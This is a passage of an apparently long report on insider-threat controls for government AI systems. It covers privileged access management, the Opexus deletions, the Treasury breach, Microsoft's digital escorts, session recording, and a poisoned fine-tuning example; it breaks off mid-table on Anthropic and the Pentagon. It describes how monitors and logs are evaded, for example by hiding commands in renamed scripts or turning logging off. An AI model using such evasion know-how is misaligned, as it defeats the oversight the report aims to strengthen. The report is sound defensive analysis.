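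A clearance is also valid only for the person who was vetted. But a supplier can replace a model overnight under the same name, and a new prompt or tool can change how the existing model behaves. The agency therefore has to repeat its tests after each such change, whereas investigators do not vet an employee again each time the employee gets new instructions.

A corrupt caseworker at the benefits agency handles 25 claims a week, whereas a fault in the model can affect all 2,000. Other agencies that use the same model may have the same fault.

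Of the controls designed for people, permissions carry over best to AI agents because they work regardless of why an agent misbehaves. An agent without permission to delete logs cannot delete them, whether it is misaligned, mistaken, following an instruction hidden in a document, or controlled by a thief. The agency can also limit an agent's permissions to a single task, which few employees would tolerate. But time limits designed for people are too loose for agents. An administrator with an hour's access may change five settings, while an agent could change 5,000, so the agency also needs to cap the number of changes.

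When an AI agent's change requires dual authorisation, the second approval should come from a person, because two copies of the same model are likely to make the same mistake.

Deterrence hardly applies to AI agents. The engineer Wang got nearly six years in prison for damaging his employer's model, and other engineers will have noticed. A model has no wages or liberty to lose. The agency can stop the harm by switching the model off, but it would be rash to rely on the threat of shutdown to make a model behave.

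Deterrence can still work on the people around the agent, provided they cannot blame the agent for what they told it to do. An administrator who wants more claims held for checks could ask the agent to make the change and later call it a malfunction, much as Ortiz could blame a stolen password. The agency should therefore log the instructions each agent receives, prevent the people who give them from editing the log, and name one employee who is accountable for what the agent does.

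## Privileged access management: the Opexus deletions and the Treasury breach

An agency can limit an AI agent's permissions to one task, but many human administrators keep theirs all year, even when they aren't working. Privileged access management (PAM) replaces that permanent access with access for a particular job. It includes the tools and rules that store administrator credentials, grant them for a limited time and log their use.

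In February 2025 Opexus, a contractor that hosts federal records, dismissed an engineer without cutting off his access, and within about an hour he had deleted some 96 databases. Less than two months earlier, the US Treasury had disclosed that intruders reached its computers and read documents through a product from BeyondTrust, a company that sells privileged access management (PAM) software. Neither case involved changing an AI model, but both involved the kinds of permission that administrators of AI systems also hold.

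### From finding the accounts to reading the log

The benefits agency would start by finding every account that can change its assistant. It can't rely on a staff list, which leaves out the accounts that programs use, the built-in administrator account on each server and the login somebody set up for a consultant two years ago. The search also has to cover the help-desk accounts that can reset logins. Engineers keep creating accounts, so the agency has to repeat the search every few weeks.

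It then moves the credentials into a vault, as it does with API keys. The PAM software replaces each password with a long random one that no administrator knows and changes it after every use, so a copied password soon stops working. Cloud platforms often have no separate administrator password to store. On those platforms, each administrator has one ordinary account, and the software temporarily adds the powerful role to it.

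Suppose the supplier has released a new version of the model, and Park, an engineer at the agency's contractor, has to move the assistant to it. Park asks for permission to change the version routing between 19:00 and 21:00 on Tuesday. The request includes the release record, which gives the new version's number and the hash of its files. An approver at the agency, outside Park's team, checks that the testers have passed that version and that two hours is a sensible length for the access.

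At 19:00 Park uses a passkey to log in to a gateway, a server that every administrator's connection has to pass through. The gateway takes the password for the routing controls from the vault and uses it to open the connection for Park. Security engineers call this a brokered session. Park never sees the password, so can't write it down or type it into a fake login page. The gateway can also restrict Park to routing commands and record the session.

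At 21:00 the gateway withdraws the permission and changes the password. It also has to close the connection, because many systems check permissions only at login and would otherwise leave Park connected.

The next morning, a member of the security staff compares the log with the request. Suppose the log shows that Park moved the assistant to the new version at 19:12, as agreed, but at 19:31 sent a fifth of its traffic to a version that is not in the release record. The gateway allowed both changes because Park had permission to give routing commands. By the time the reviewer notices, the wrong version has been handling that traffic all night. To block the second change, the routing software would have to check each version against the approved list before using it.

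### Counting exposed hours

Security teams sometimes measure the benefit of temporary access in account-hours. Suppose 20 people who work on the assistant have permanently privileged accounts. A thief can use a stolen account at any hour, so the accounts are exposed for 20 × 8,760 = 175,200 account-hours a year. If each person has privileged access only for the four hours a week they need it, the total falls to 20 × 4 × 52 = 4,160, or about 2.4% of the original.

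That is a fair guide to the risk from a thief who tries a stolen credential at a random moment, but not to the risk from an insider, who can request access, give a plausible reason and do the damage during the approved hours. Malware on an administrator's laptop can also wait for a session to open.

The measure counts every hour of access equally, but four hours is more than enough time for an attack. The Opexus engineer deleted a database every 35 seconds on average. An hour of access to the logs is also more useful to someone with something to hide than an hour of access to the prompt.

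The 4,160 hours exclude accounts that are always privileged. Two permanent emergency accounts would add 17,520 account-hours, more than four times the total for all 20 administrators. The people who run the PAM software also need monitoring, since they may be able to grant themselves any access.

### Emergency accounts and separate computers

If the PAM gateway fails while the assistant is producing nonsense, nobody can get permission to fix the assistant. Agencies therefore keep one or two emergency accounts, often called break-glass accounts, that work without the PAM system. The benefits agency could lock the security keys for two such accounts in safes in different buildings and require two people to open each safe. Any login would alert the security staff at once, and the agency would replace the credential afterwards. Staff should also test the accounts every few months, because otherwise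 they may not discover until an outage that somebody changed a setting and locked the accounts out.

An emergency account also protects an agency from an administrator who won't cooperate. In 2008 Terry Childs, the main administrator of San Francisco's city network, refused to give up its credentials even after the police detained him. He eventually gave them to the mayor, according to the SANS Internet Storm Center, which recommends that several people have access to every system. With a vault, an agency can follow that advice and still apply least privilege, because several people can request access without any of them holding it permanently.

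A brokered session hides the password from malware on Park's laptop, but the malware can still type into the open session. The remedy is a separate computer used only for administrative work, which has no email, runs only approved programs and connects only to the gateway. The emails carrying SugarGh0st would not have reached such a machine, and the second Binance engineer could not have opened a fake employer's coding test on it.

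Some organisations try to save money by giving administrators a secure window on their ordinary laptops. This protects them less than it seems to, because malware on the laptop can read the screen and keystrokes in that window. It is safer for administrators to work on a secure computer and open a remote window for email. People dislike carrying a second laptop, and an engineer who gets a call at 3 a.m. will use whichever one is nearer, so the gateway has to refuse connections from any machine except the secure computer.

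### The twins at Opexus

Opexus supplied software to more than 45 federal agencies and kept some of their data on its own servers in Virginia. Agencies used its products to run audits and investigations and to answer requests under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA). Opexus hired Muneeb Akhter as an engineer in October 2023 and his twin brother, Sohaib, in March 2024.

Both brothers had been to prison after pleading guilty in 2015 to conspiring to break into government computers, among other charges. Sohaib had taken passport and visa information while working as a contractor at the State Department, and the brothers had planned to install a device there that would give them remote access. Claims Journal's *Hack of Contractor Was at Root of Massive Federal Data Breach* (2025), a reprint of a Bloomberg investigation, describes these crimes and how Opexus learned of them. When the company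 wanted Sohaib to work with the inspector general of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), the FDIC ran its own background check. Its officials then warned Opexus's head of security that the brothers were insider threats.

The brothers had misused their access before Opexus dismissed them. On 1 February 2025 Muneeb asked Sohaib for the password of someone who had filed a job discrimination complaint with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC). Opexus maintained the website for these complaints. Sohaib ran a database query and passed on the readable password, according to the Justice Department's *Federal Jury Convicts Virgina Man*, and somebody used it to enter that person's email. The site should have stored only hashes of passwords.

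The Justice Department's *Superseding Indictment* (2026) alleges that Muneeb also copied about 5,400 usernames and passwords from Opexus's network and got into email accounts hundreds of times, because people had used the same password for both. He allegedly entered airline, hotel and bank accounts too, and kept doing so until December 2025, ten months after he lost his job. Cutting off his access when he was dismissed could not have cancelled any passwords he had already copied.

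On 18 February Opexus dismissed both brothers in an online meeting. The indictment gives this timeline, with approximate times:

| Time | Alleged event |
|---|---|
| 4:50 p.m. | Opexus dismisses the brothers and disables Sohaib's account |
| 4:55 | Sohaib tries to connect and fails; Muneeb succeeds and tells him |
| 4:56 | Muneeb locks other users out of an agency's database and deletes it |
| 4:58 | He deletes a live Department of Homeland Security database |
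| 4:59 | He asks an AI tool how to clear the system logs |
| 5:14 | Sohaib says the authorities will probably raid the house |
| 5:44 | Muneeb asks the AI tool how to clear the logs on Windows Server 2012 |
| 5:52 | The deletions end, at about 96 databases |
| 6:22 | Muneeb starts copying 1,805 EEOC files from his company laptop to a USB drive |

The sources differ on how many databases were deleted and how long it took. Mandiant, a security firm that investigated for a law firm involved in a recent Opexus merger, counted more than 30 deleted databases, and prosecutors later put the number at about 96. The announcement of Sohaib's conviction says the deletions took "several hours", but the indictment puts them all within 56 minutes.

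Opexus said it helped its customers restore data, but its own investigation found that some of it was permanently lost. Several agencies told people that FOIA requests filed over four days in February had disappeared. At the Export-Import Bank, the failure affected a month of requests. Opexus also told customers it had no evidence that the brothers had taken sensitive information, although Mandiant found that Muneeb's account had copied the 1,805 files. Experts at one affected agency said this contradiction raised "serious concerns" about the company's claims.

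### What happened to the brothers in court

Both men denied wrongdoing when Bloomberg interviewed them in 2025, but both signed plea agreements on 15 April 2026. Muneeb pleaded guilty that day to four of the ten counts against him, two of computer fraud and two of wire fraud. His plea leaves some allegations unsettled, including the charge that he stole tax information on at least 450 people.

Sohaib backed out of pleading guilty halfway through his plea hearing. When the judge asked whether the plea was his own choice, he answered "no", according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2026). He represented himself at trial, where the judge let prosecutors use the statement of facts he had signed with the plea agreement. On 7 May a jury convicted him of conspiracy to commit computer fraud, password trafficking and illegally possessing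 a firearm. He faces up to 21 years in prison.

The court originally scheduled Sohaib's sentencing for 9 September. The Justice Department's case page, *United States vs. Muneeb Akhter and Sohaib Akhter*, last updated in July, lists a sentencing hearing on 16 December 2026 without identifying which brother it is for.

### What vetting missed

Opexus had run background checks on both brothers, but the checks covered only seven years, and the convictions were more than eight years old when it hired each of them. In CyberScoop's *Opexus claims background checks missed red flags on twins*, the company said it now checks ten years and that the people who hired the twins no longer work there.

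A ten-year check would have found the twins' convictions. But if the period runs from the date of conviction, anyone convicted with them in June 2015 could have passed such a check from the summer of 2025. CyberScoop noted that an ordinary web search for either twin's name would have revealed the crimes. For a job with access to federal investigation files, an employer can reasonably search court records without a time limit. It does not have to reject everyone with an old conviction, but a conviction for abusing access to government computers is directly relevant to a job that gives the same access.

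Sohaib told Bloomberg that Opexus hired him on the understanding that his security clearances would come through, that they never did, and that the company kept moving him from task to task. If that is right, he could query the EEOC's database while his clearance was still pending. An agency can require its contractors to withhold such access until the checks are complete.

Vetting can fail even when an employer makes all the usual checks. In 2024 KnowBe4, a security-training company, hired a software engineer for its internal AI team after video interviews, background checks and references. The engineer's new computer began loading malware as soon as it arrived, according to KnowBe4's *Incident Report Summary* (2024). KnowBe4 said it lost no data. Employers have to assume that some harmful people will pass vetting, and give new staff little access at first.

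### Cutting off access before giving notice

Opexus removed Sohaib's access in time to block his attempt to connect five minutes after his dismissal, but it removed Muneeb's too late. A company spokesperson later told CyberScoop that "the terminations were not handled in an appropriate manner". Opexus responded by retraining its human resources staff.

Human resources usually tells the security staff in advance when the meeting will take place, and they use the list of accounts that PAM requires to look up everything the employee can reach. Just before the employee hears the news, the security staff disable the account, end any open sessions, cancel its tokens and block the company laptop. An online meeting has to run on something that does not depend on the employee's account, or disabling the account will end the call.

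Muneeb allegedly copied the EEOC files from his company laptop an hour and a half after his dismissal. If the files were stored on the laptop itself, disabling his network account would not have stopped him, and Opexus would have needed software that locks a laptop remotely or blocks writing to USB drives.

After his dismissal, Sohaib emailed dozens of federal employees, claiming that everyone at Opexus used the same username and password to access the databases. He had reason to embarrass the company, and the FBI was looking into the claim. If it was true, anyone who left could have kept using that login until Opexus changed it.

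Former employees can also use a colleague's account. Outside government, Maxwell Schultz of Ohio attacked a computer network after being fired and caused more than $860,000 in losses. Investigators first looked into the wrong account because Schultz had used another employee's, according to Insurance Journal's *Ohio Man Sentenced for Causing $860K in Computer Fraud Losses* (2026). Phishing-resistant MFA makes it harder to log in as someone else.

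Cutting off access in advance can seem insulting, since most people who lose their jobs do no harm. An employer can reduce the insult by doing it to everyone, including the chief engineer, and by letting people collect personal files later. Otherwise a manager has to guess who might retaliate. Opexus had more warning than most employers get, and could have suspended both brothers' right to delete databases on the day the FDIC called, while it decided what to do about their jobs.

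Temporary access would have made the mistake with Muneeb's account less harmful. He could still have connected at 4:55, but he could not have deleted anything unless someone at Opexus approved his request.

### Logs and backups that administrators cannot delete

One minute after deleting the Homeland Security database, Muneeb asked how to clear the logs. The Justice Department alleges that the brothers also deleted event logs and that an accomplice later wiped both men's company laptops. Some records must have survived, since prosecutors could time the deletions to the minute.

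The separate log store that the benefits agency's security staff run would defeat such an attempt, provided each entry reaches it within seconds. Write-once storage also prevents anyone, including the people who run the store, from changing or deleting an entry before a set date. The security staff also need an alert if a server stops sending entries, because somebody who cannot erase old entries may turn off logging instead.

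A log helps more when somebody acts on it during the attack. If a security officer had seen an alert and cut Muneeb off within five minutes, he would have deleted about nine databases at his average pace. Software can react faster, for example by blocking an administrator from deleting more than one database an hour without a second person's approval. In February 2026 Senator Bill Cassidy, chair of the Senate HELP Committee (2026), wrote to Opexus to ask what safeguards it had against mass deletion and whether it had recovered the databases.

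Backups limit the damage once these measures have failed. The lost FOIA requests dated from 14 February onwards, four days before the deletions, so the last usable backup may have been from that day. This is a guess, because the agencies' emails mentioned only a "data failure" at Opexus. If the benefits agency backs up its claims every night, a deletion would lose at most one working day's claims, about 400. The backups need a separate administrator and login, or the person who deletes the database can delete the copies too. Staff also have to practise restoring them.

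The agency should back up the assistant's prompts, retrieved documents, fine-tuning data and settings as well as the claims. It needs old copies because tampering can go unnoticed for much longer than deletion. If somebody changed a page of the policy manual three weeks ago, last night's backup contains the same change. Staff can compare hashes across the older copies to find the last one from before the edit.

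### A stolen key at the Treasury

The Treasury's intruders had never worked there. They got in through BeyondTrust's Remote Support, which the department's support staff used to control employees' computers remotely and fix problems. The Treasury used a version that BeyondTrust ran in the cloud.

The Treasury Department (2024) told the Senate Banking Committee in a letter of 30 December 2024 that an intruder had obtained a key BeyondTrust used to secure its service. The intruder used the key to override the service's security, take remote control of some employees' workstations and read unclassified documents. The department blamed a hacking group sponsored by the Chinese state. By the date of the letter, the service was offline and the department had found no evidence that the intruder still had access.

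The key was an API key that also let the thieves reset passwords for local accounts on BeyondTrust's service, according to TechNadu's *US Treasury Breached via BeyondTrust’s Remote Support by Chinese State-Sponsored Actors*. They therefore did not have to phish anyone at the Treasury. Strong MFA on employees' own logins would probably not have stopped them, because they came in through an already trusted channel.

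The Stack noted that when the Treasury disclosed the breach, BeyondTrust had not said how the attackers stole the key. The company's investigators had also found two flaws in the software, one of which let an attacker run commands without logging in. TechNadu reported that the attackers used those flaws to get into the Treasury, but the department's letter mentions only the key.

According to the security company Wiz, BeyondTrust first noticed suspicious activity on 2 December. BeyondTrust had identified the stolen key by 5 December and cancelled it, but the Treasury learned of the theft only on 8 December. During those three days, the department did not know to search its own computers for traces of an intruder. According to the Treasury's letter, detailed logs helped with the response.

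### One vault or twenty hiding places

Tools that manage privileged access need broad access themselves. Remote support software can control any computer it is installed on, and a PAM vault holds every administrator's credentials, so anyone who takes over the tool gets all of that at once. A supplier that serves many customers is also a more attractive target than any one of them. BeyondTrust said that the intruders had affected "a limited number" of its Remote Support customers, according to TechTarget.

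Supporters of PAM reply that scattered credentials are worse. Without a vault, the benefits agency's 20 administrators would keep their passwords in browsers, notebooks and old scripts. If each administrator has an independent 5% chance of losing a password to a thief in a given year, the chance that at least one does is about 64%, and the agency loses an average of one password a year. If thieves have a 2% chance each year of breaking into a vault that holds all 20 passwords, the agency is far less likely to lose any, and its average loss falls to 0.4 passwords a year.

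Those percentages are invented, and the answer depends on them. If the vault had a 10% chance of being broken into each year, the agency would lose two passwords a year on average, twice as many as without the vault. A break-in would also expose every password at once, which could be worse than losing a few over several years. But for tampering with an AI system, the first theft may matter most, because one account, such as the contractor's platform administrator, can be enough to change thousands of decisions. Even at 10%, the vault makes that first theft less likely.

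A vault also makes a theft easier to deal with. BeyondTrust detected suspicious use of its service and cancelled the key within about three days. If a thief copies a password from an administrator's notebook, there may be no record of the theft, and nobody will know which password to change. A vault is a good idea as long as somebody watches it closely and it does not hold every credential.

The benefits agency can keep the credentials for its logs and backups in a separate vault with different administrators, so that a thief who breaks into the main vault cannot also erase the evidence. It can set its remote support software to require the employee at the computer to accept each session, though this helps only if a supplier's key cannot override the setting. Its contract can require the supplier to report a suspected theft within hours. The agency should also keep remote support software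 off the administrators' dedicated computers, since someone can bring a replacement if one stops working.

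## Supervised and recorded sessions: Microsoft's digital escorts

A PAM gateway can limit an administrator's access to the hours between 19:00 and 21:00, but someone still has to judge what the administrator does in that time. A colleague can watch live, or the gateway can record the session for someone to check later. For nearly a decade, Microsoft used live watchers, called digital escorts, when engineers abroad, including some in China, helped maintain the Pentagon's cloud systems. ProPublica, a nonprofit newsroom, revealed the arrangement in July 2025 and found that the escorts often could not understand the commands they were supposed to check. The case concerned general cloud maintenance, but AI models in a government cloud run on machines that need the same kind of maintenance.

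### How an escorted session worked

The Pentagon requires anyone who handles its sensitive data to be a US citizen, US national or permanent resident, but Microsoft had large operations in India, China and Europe. Indy Crowley, the manager Microsoft sent to reassure federal officials, told ProPublica that Pentagon officials suggested hiring US citizens to maintain the cloud directly, which Microsoft thought would cost too much. He called having Americans with security clearances supervise the foreign engineers "the path of least resistance". A former employee who worked on security strategy remembers opposing the plan as too risky, though Crowley does not recall the discussion. Microsoft began using these supervisors, known as digital escorts, in about 2016.

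A session began when an engineer, in China for example, filed a ticket to take on a repair. An escort in the United States picked up the ticket and met the engineer on a video call. The engineer briefly described the job, such as updating a firewall, and sent the commands, which the escort pasted into the federal system. Some of these systems held data at Impact Level 5, the same level as the GenAI.mil portal.

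Insight Global, a staffing contractor, advertised an escort job in January 2025 at a starting rate of $18 an hour. Applicants needed a clearance, but technical skills were only "highly preferred". Its team of about 50 handled hundreds of interactions a month with Microsoft's engineers in China. One escort told ProPublica they could not tell whether the commands were malicious. Matthew Erickson, a former Microsoft engineer who worked on the system, agreed that if a script called "fix_servers.sh" did something harmful, the escorts "would have no idea". Insight Global said it assessed every candidate's technical skills and trained the people it hired.

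Escorting is an old practice for repairs inside restricted buildings. Under NIST's guidance for that work, the escort must be both cleared and technically qualified. Microsoft's remote escorts had the clearance but often lacked the technical qualification. Two people took part in every change, as in dual authorisation, but often only the engineer understood the change.

### Microsoft's defence

Microsoft said its foreign engineers had no direct access to customers' data or systems. Escorts entered the engineers' commands for them, but if an escort pastes in commands without understanding them, the engineer has nearly as much control as someone with direct access.

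The company also pointed to its audit logs, automated code reviews, and an internal review called Lockbox, in which an employee in the United States checked requests. Pradeep Nair, a former vice president who helped develop the escort system, said these controls left minimal risk. Outsiders cannot judge how well they worked, because Microsoft would not explain how Lockbox operated. The anonymous escort expected someone to catch a malicious update eventually, but did not know whether the update would do damage first.

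ProPublica did not identify any attack by an escorted engineer, and said it was difficult to know whether one had happened. Its experts worried about China in particular because Chinese law gives officials broad power to collect data, and an engineer there would find it hard to refuse them. Erickson saw no extra threat from employees in other countries. That view seems to understate the risk from China, but an escort who cannot read a script will also miss sabotage by an American engineer. The Akhter twins at Opexus were working in the United States.

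Microsoft said it had told the government about the escorts. ProPublica obtained the 125-page security plan that the company gave the Pentagon in February 2025. In it, Microsoft wrote that a screened operator escorted "non-screened personnel", but did not mention that some of those people were foreigners working abroad, or that the escorts could be a staffing company's contractors. The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which runs the Pentagon's networks, accepted the plan. John Sherman, a former Pentagon chief information officer, blamed officials for not asking Microsoft exactly the right question. An agency can avoid this by asking for the country, employer and qualifications of everyone who takes part in a session, including people who only give advice.

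The anonymous escort said they had raised the skills gap with Microsoft over several years, and Microsoft had thanked them each time. In 2024 Tom Schiller, a former Insight Global contractor, reported the practice to a Pentagon hotline. DISA's inspector general interviewed him, closed the case that August and referred the matter to management.

### What the Pentagon and Congress changed

Three days after the article, Microsoft said that engineers in China would no longer provide technical support for the Pentagon's cloud, according to the Washington Examiner's *Microsoft no longer using Chinese engineers to maintain Pentagon computer systems* (2025). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a two-week review of foreign involvement in the department's cloud services (Edwards, 2025). In August he sent Microsoft a letter of concern, ordered an outside audit of the escort programme and opened an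 investigation into whether the engineers had put anything in the code, according to ProPublica. Engineers in China had also worked on cloud systems for other departments, including Justice and the Treasury.

Hegseth had written that foreign engineers from any country should never maintain the Pentagon's systems. His department then said that escorted foreigners might still be acceptable for some work, depending on their country, if they had view-only access. New Pentagon rules in September banned staff from adversarial countries and required escorts to be technically qualified in the systems they gave access to. Logs had to identify both the escort and the engineer and record the commands they ran and the settings they changed, ProPublica reported.

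Dudley and Burke (2025) report in *Trump Signs Defense Bill Prohibiting China-Based Engineers in Pentagon IT Work*, reprinted in Asia Times, that Congress put the ban into the annual defence law in December 2025 and that it covers China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. According to GovWin IQ's *Cloud Computing Provisions in the FY 2026 NDAA* (2025), the ban applies to both direct and indirect access, even when a US citizen supervises. Microsoft's argument that its engineers never touched the system would therefore not help it under the new law.

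Accounts differ on whom the ban covers. GovWin IQ says it applies to citizens of those countries, whereas Nextgov's *Defense authorization bill includes billions for cyber, intelligence matters* (2025) says it applies to people physically located in them. The first reading would bar a Chinese citizen in Seattle from the work, while the second would bar an American in Shanghai. A contractor has to check the law's wording before deciding whom to move off a project.

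When the law passed, the Pentagon did not tell ProPublica what had happened to Hegseth's investigation and audit. The law required another audit, which the Pentagon's inspector general began in March 2026, according to the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of Access to DoD Cloud Computing Environments by Contractors* (2026).

DISA revised its guide for cloud providers on 30 June 2026. InfusionPoints' *DoW CSP SRG V1R7* (2026), an analysis by a consultancy that sells help with the guide, says that escorting is now only for physical visits by people such as cleaners and delivery staff. It says that anyone who runs commands or gives technical support must themselves meet the personnel rules, including a background investigation. If InfusionPoints is right, the Pentagon improved live supervision in September 2025 and largely abandoned it for remote work nine months later. The engineers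 who remain have passed a background check, but the Akhter twins had too, so someone still has to review what these engineers do.

### How session recording works

A relay machine between the administrator and the system, such as the PAM gateway, usually records the session. The administrator's encrypted connection ends at the relay, which opens a second one to the server, so the relay can read everything the administrator and the server send each other. The agency owns the relay, and the administrator knows about it.

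Keystrokes are the simplest thing to record, but a keystroke log can omit the most important part of a session, such as the contents of a 200-line script that an escort pastes by pressing two keys.

A record of **commands** contains the text that reaches the server, including anything the escort pasted, and the server's replies. But a script such as "fix_servers.sh" can be run with a single line, and any harmful instructions would be inside the file, where this record doesn't show them. The recording software therefore also needs to save a copy of the file, and the server needs to log each program the script starts.

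**Screen video** is useful when an administrator works by clicking, as on a settings page. Video takes much longer to search than text, so some products link the two. Ekran System's *Keylogger Software for Monitoring and Recording Keystrokes* describes attaching each keystroke to the video frame recorded when the user typed it.

In an escorted session, all three would attribute the actions to the escort, who typed the commands and whose account was used. The engineer gave the instructions on the call, so investigators would also need a record of the call and its chat messages to trace those actions to the engineer.

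The relay should send the recording to a separate store in short pieces while the session is running. The software can include the previous piece's hash in each new one, so that removing or altering a piece breaks the chain. Someone who controls the store could alter a piece and recompute the later hashes, so the software must also send the latest hash every few minutes to a system run by different people. Write-once storage gives further protection.

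Alert software checks the session against a list of forbidden or unusual actions and can pause it until a supervisor allows it to continue. An insider can evade a rule against a particular command by putting the command in a script under another name. Alerts triggered by effects, such as a server no longer sending log entries, are harder to avoid. The reviewer who compares the recording with the original request needs to know the system well enough to notice a step that does not belong.

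### What the rules require on classified networks

The US government has a broader requirement called user activity monitoring (UAM), which follows a person on any device they use for government information, whether or not they are an administrator. A 2014 directive on national security systems, CNSSD 504, sets the minimum. NITTF's *How CNSSD 504 Defines UAM* (2017), a bulletin from the National Insider Threat Task Force, says that every executive agency should be able to do five things:

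- record keystrokes
- capture the full content of applications, such as emails, chats and data exports
- capture the screen
- track a file after someone has renamed or moved it
- link all of this to a particular user

The agency should then feed the results into software that flags unusual behaviour. The list is better for catching document theft than for catching tampering with an AI model, because nothing on it would show what a model learns from a set of training examples.

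Federal News Network's *How monitoring user activity on unclassified networks can help protect classified networks* notes that monitoring is mandatory on classified networks but not on unclassified ones. GenAI.mil holds unclassified data, as did the systems the escorts maintained. The benefits agency would also have to decide for itself how much to monitor.

Agencies have been slow to comply even where monitoring is compulsory. Defense One (2023) reported on a review by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, of the Energy Department, which oversees America's nuclear weapons laboratories. The department set up its insider programme in 2014 but had still not implemented seven required measures, despite nearly 50 findings and recommendations from independent reviewers. Concerns about its monitoring of classified networks also continued.

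### What a recording misses in AI work

Suppose the benefits agency records Park, the contractor's engineer, starting a fine-tuning job. The video shows Park choosing a file of 5,000 decision letters, leaving the settings unchanged and clicking "start", none of which is unusual. Three weeks earlier, a colleague with permission to add letters had put 250 harsh ones in the file, but neither Park nor the reviewer has any reason to open it.

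To find out what the job did, the reviewer needs four more records:

| Record | What it adds to the video |
|---|---|
| Data differences | Which letters are new, missing or reworded since the last approved set, and who changed them |
| Code version | The exact training program and settings that the job used |
| Model hashes | Which weights went in, which came out, and whether the same file later went live |
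| Behaviour tests | How the new model's recommendations on old claims differ from the old model's |

In this example, the data differences would list the 250 letters and the colleague's account. The tests might show the new model recommending further checks on 140 of 1,000 old claims, up from 100. A legitimate policy change could have the same effect, so the test result alone would not explain the increase. A reviewer who had the list and knew the policy manual could see in an afternoon that the letters apply one rule more harshly than the manual does.

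The training software has to link the records itself by putting the same job number on each of them. If Park could attach the data comparison by hand, Park could cheat by attaching a clean one from another job. The software also has to save the exact data it used, because someone may change the shared file the next day. Even the linked records might not expose a backdoor.

The 2025 defence law also required the Pentagon to write a security policy for its AI systems that covers data poisoning and unauthorised access, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). Keeping joined records like these would be a practical way to carry out that policy.

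### Who watches the recordings

Recording sessions takes much less work than watching them. A hypothetical department with 40 administrators, each doing three recorded hours of privileged work on 220 days a year, would produce 40 × 3 × 220 = 26,400 hours of recordings. A full-time employee works about 1,760 hours a year, so watching everything would take 15 people. Watching 5% would take 1,320 hours, or three quarters of one full-time post, not counting the time reviewers spend writing notes or asking questions.

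If the reviewer chooses that 5% at random, a harmful act on a single day has a 95% chance of going unwatched. The insider would have to repeat it on 14 different days before the chance of being watched at least once exceeded 50%. The reviewer might also watch the right session without understanding it, as the escorts did.

It is better to let software search all the recorded commands and pick sessions for a person to watch. If 2% of the recorded hours involve changes to prompts, routing, training data or logs, the reviewer can watch all 528 of those hours and have 792 left for random checks on the rest. These checks are worth keeping because an insider may learn which actions the software looks for.

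False alarms can use up the reviewer's time. The 40 administrators work a combined 8,800 days a year. A rule that wrongly flags 1% of those days produces 88 false alarms, which take 264 hours to watch. A rule that wrongly flags 10% produces 880, which take 2,640 hours, twice what the reviewer has. Reviewers in that position start closing alerts unread, so the department should tighten the rule or hire more reviewers.

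### Whether monitoring deters or detects insiders

The National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Insider Threat Guide* (2024) says that agencies with mature programmes are better prepared to deter and detect insiders before they do serious harm. The Center promotes such programmes, and its claim is not a measurement. The programmes' effect would be hard to measure, because an agency cannot count the insiders it missed or the employees it deterred.

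Individual cases are more informative about detection than deterrence. The logs at Opexus did not deter Muneeb Akhter, though they probably helped prosecutors afterwards, and login records at ByteDance pointed to Tian Keyu once engineers looked in the right place. Both cases suggest that records help identify who did something once people know that something is wrong. Recordings can stop harm while it is happening only if someone is watching them or software can end the session.

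Monitoring may deter careful people more than angry ones, though these cases cannot confirm it. A recording may be more likely to deter an engineer who hopes to shift benefit decisions unnoticed for a year than one who has just lost his job and expects to be arrested anyway.

### Objections from the staff

Employees object that constant monitoring invades their privacy, since a keystroke recorder can capture a message to a doctor as well as a change to the prompt. The benefits agency can avoid most of this problem by recording only at the gateway, where people do nothing but administrative work, and by telling employees that it does this. Suppliers offer other compromises. DTEX's *Proactive Insider Risk Management for the Public Sector* (2024) describes capturing screens and keystrokes only after somebody has flagged a user for closer observation. This protects most employees but leaves the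 behaviour that aroused suspicion unrecorded. Ekran System's *User Activity Monitoring (UAM) Software* replaces names with random aliases until there is an incident, although in a team of four a reviewer can probably guess who was on duty.

The danger to whistleblowers is more serious. If managers can search the recordings, they can look for whoever contacted an inspector general or a journalist. Schiller's complaint was about the sort of weakness that the people running an insider programme should want to hear about. The Department of Defense's *DoDI 5205.16* (2024) requires the Pentagon's insider programme to comply with whistleblower protections, but a rule does not stop a manager from searching for an employee's name. The agency should leave hotlines and legal advice out of the recordings, and give the recordings to a team outside the administrators' chain of command. That team's searches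 need a log too. Everfox's *EverShield User Activity Monitoring (UAM)* (2025) describes such a log, which the operators cannot alter, under the name "watch the watcher". The log works only if someone independent reads it, and an employee who fears the head of the agency may not trust these safeguards.

Recordings also capture secrets. CurrentWare's *User Activity Monitoring Software Built for Productivity, Security & Compliance* explains that its product does not record keystrokes because doing so would store passwords and private messages in a tool meant to reduce risk. CurrentWare is defending its own product, but the point is sound. A thief who broke into the benefits agency's recordings could watch administrators open claimants' files. Brokered sessions keep most administrator passwords out of the recordings, and the software can blank out fields that hold personal data. Encryption and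 tight limits on who can view the recordings help protect whatever sensitive material remains. DTEX's *CNSSD 504 Requirements Mapping* lists both, along with monitoring of the people who administer the system.

The agency can also delete recordings sooner, but it may then lose evidence of interference that is discovered late. According to his former colleagues, Tian's interference at ByteDance went untraced for nearly five months, so a 90-day limit would have erased the records of the first two months. The agency could delete the video after 90 days, since it holds most of the private material, and keep the commands, hashes and data differences for several years.

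## What a supplier can still change: Anthropic and the Pentagon

Microsoft needed escorts because its engineers' commands reached a live Pentagon system. The maker of an AI model may have no such access once the customer has a copy on its own network. One issue in Anthropic's 2026 lawsuits against the Pentagon was whether the company could still alter or disable its Claude models after the department had deployed them.

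The dispute began in autumn 2025, during contract talks about putting Claude on the GenAI.mil portal, when the Pentagon asked for the right to put it to "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until 27 February 2026 to drop them. It refused, and that day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. On 3 March Hegseth formally designated the company a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers who might sabotage government technology. Two days later the department's chief information officer gave its offices 180 days to remove Claude.

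### What the Pentagon feared

Emil Michael, the department's research chief, made the case for the designation in a four-page memorandum dated 2 March. Judge Lin quoted it at length in the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), and set out Anthropic's evidence on the same points:

| Michael's concern | Anthropic's evidence |
|---|---|
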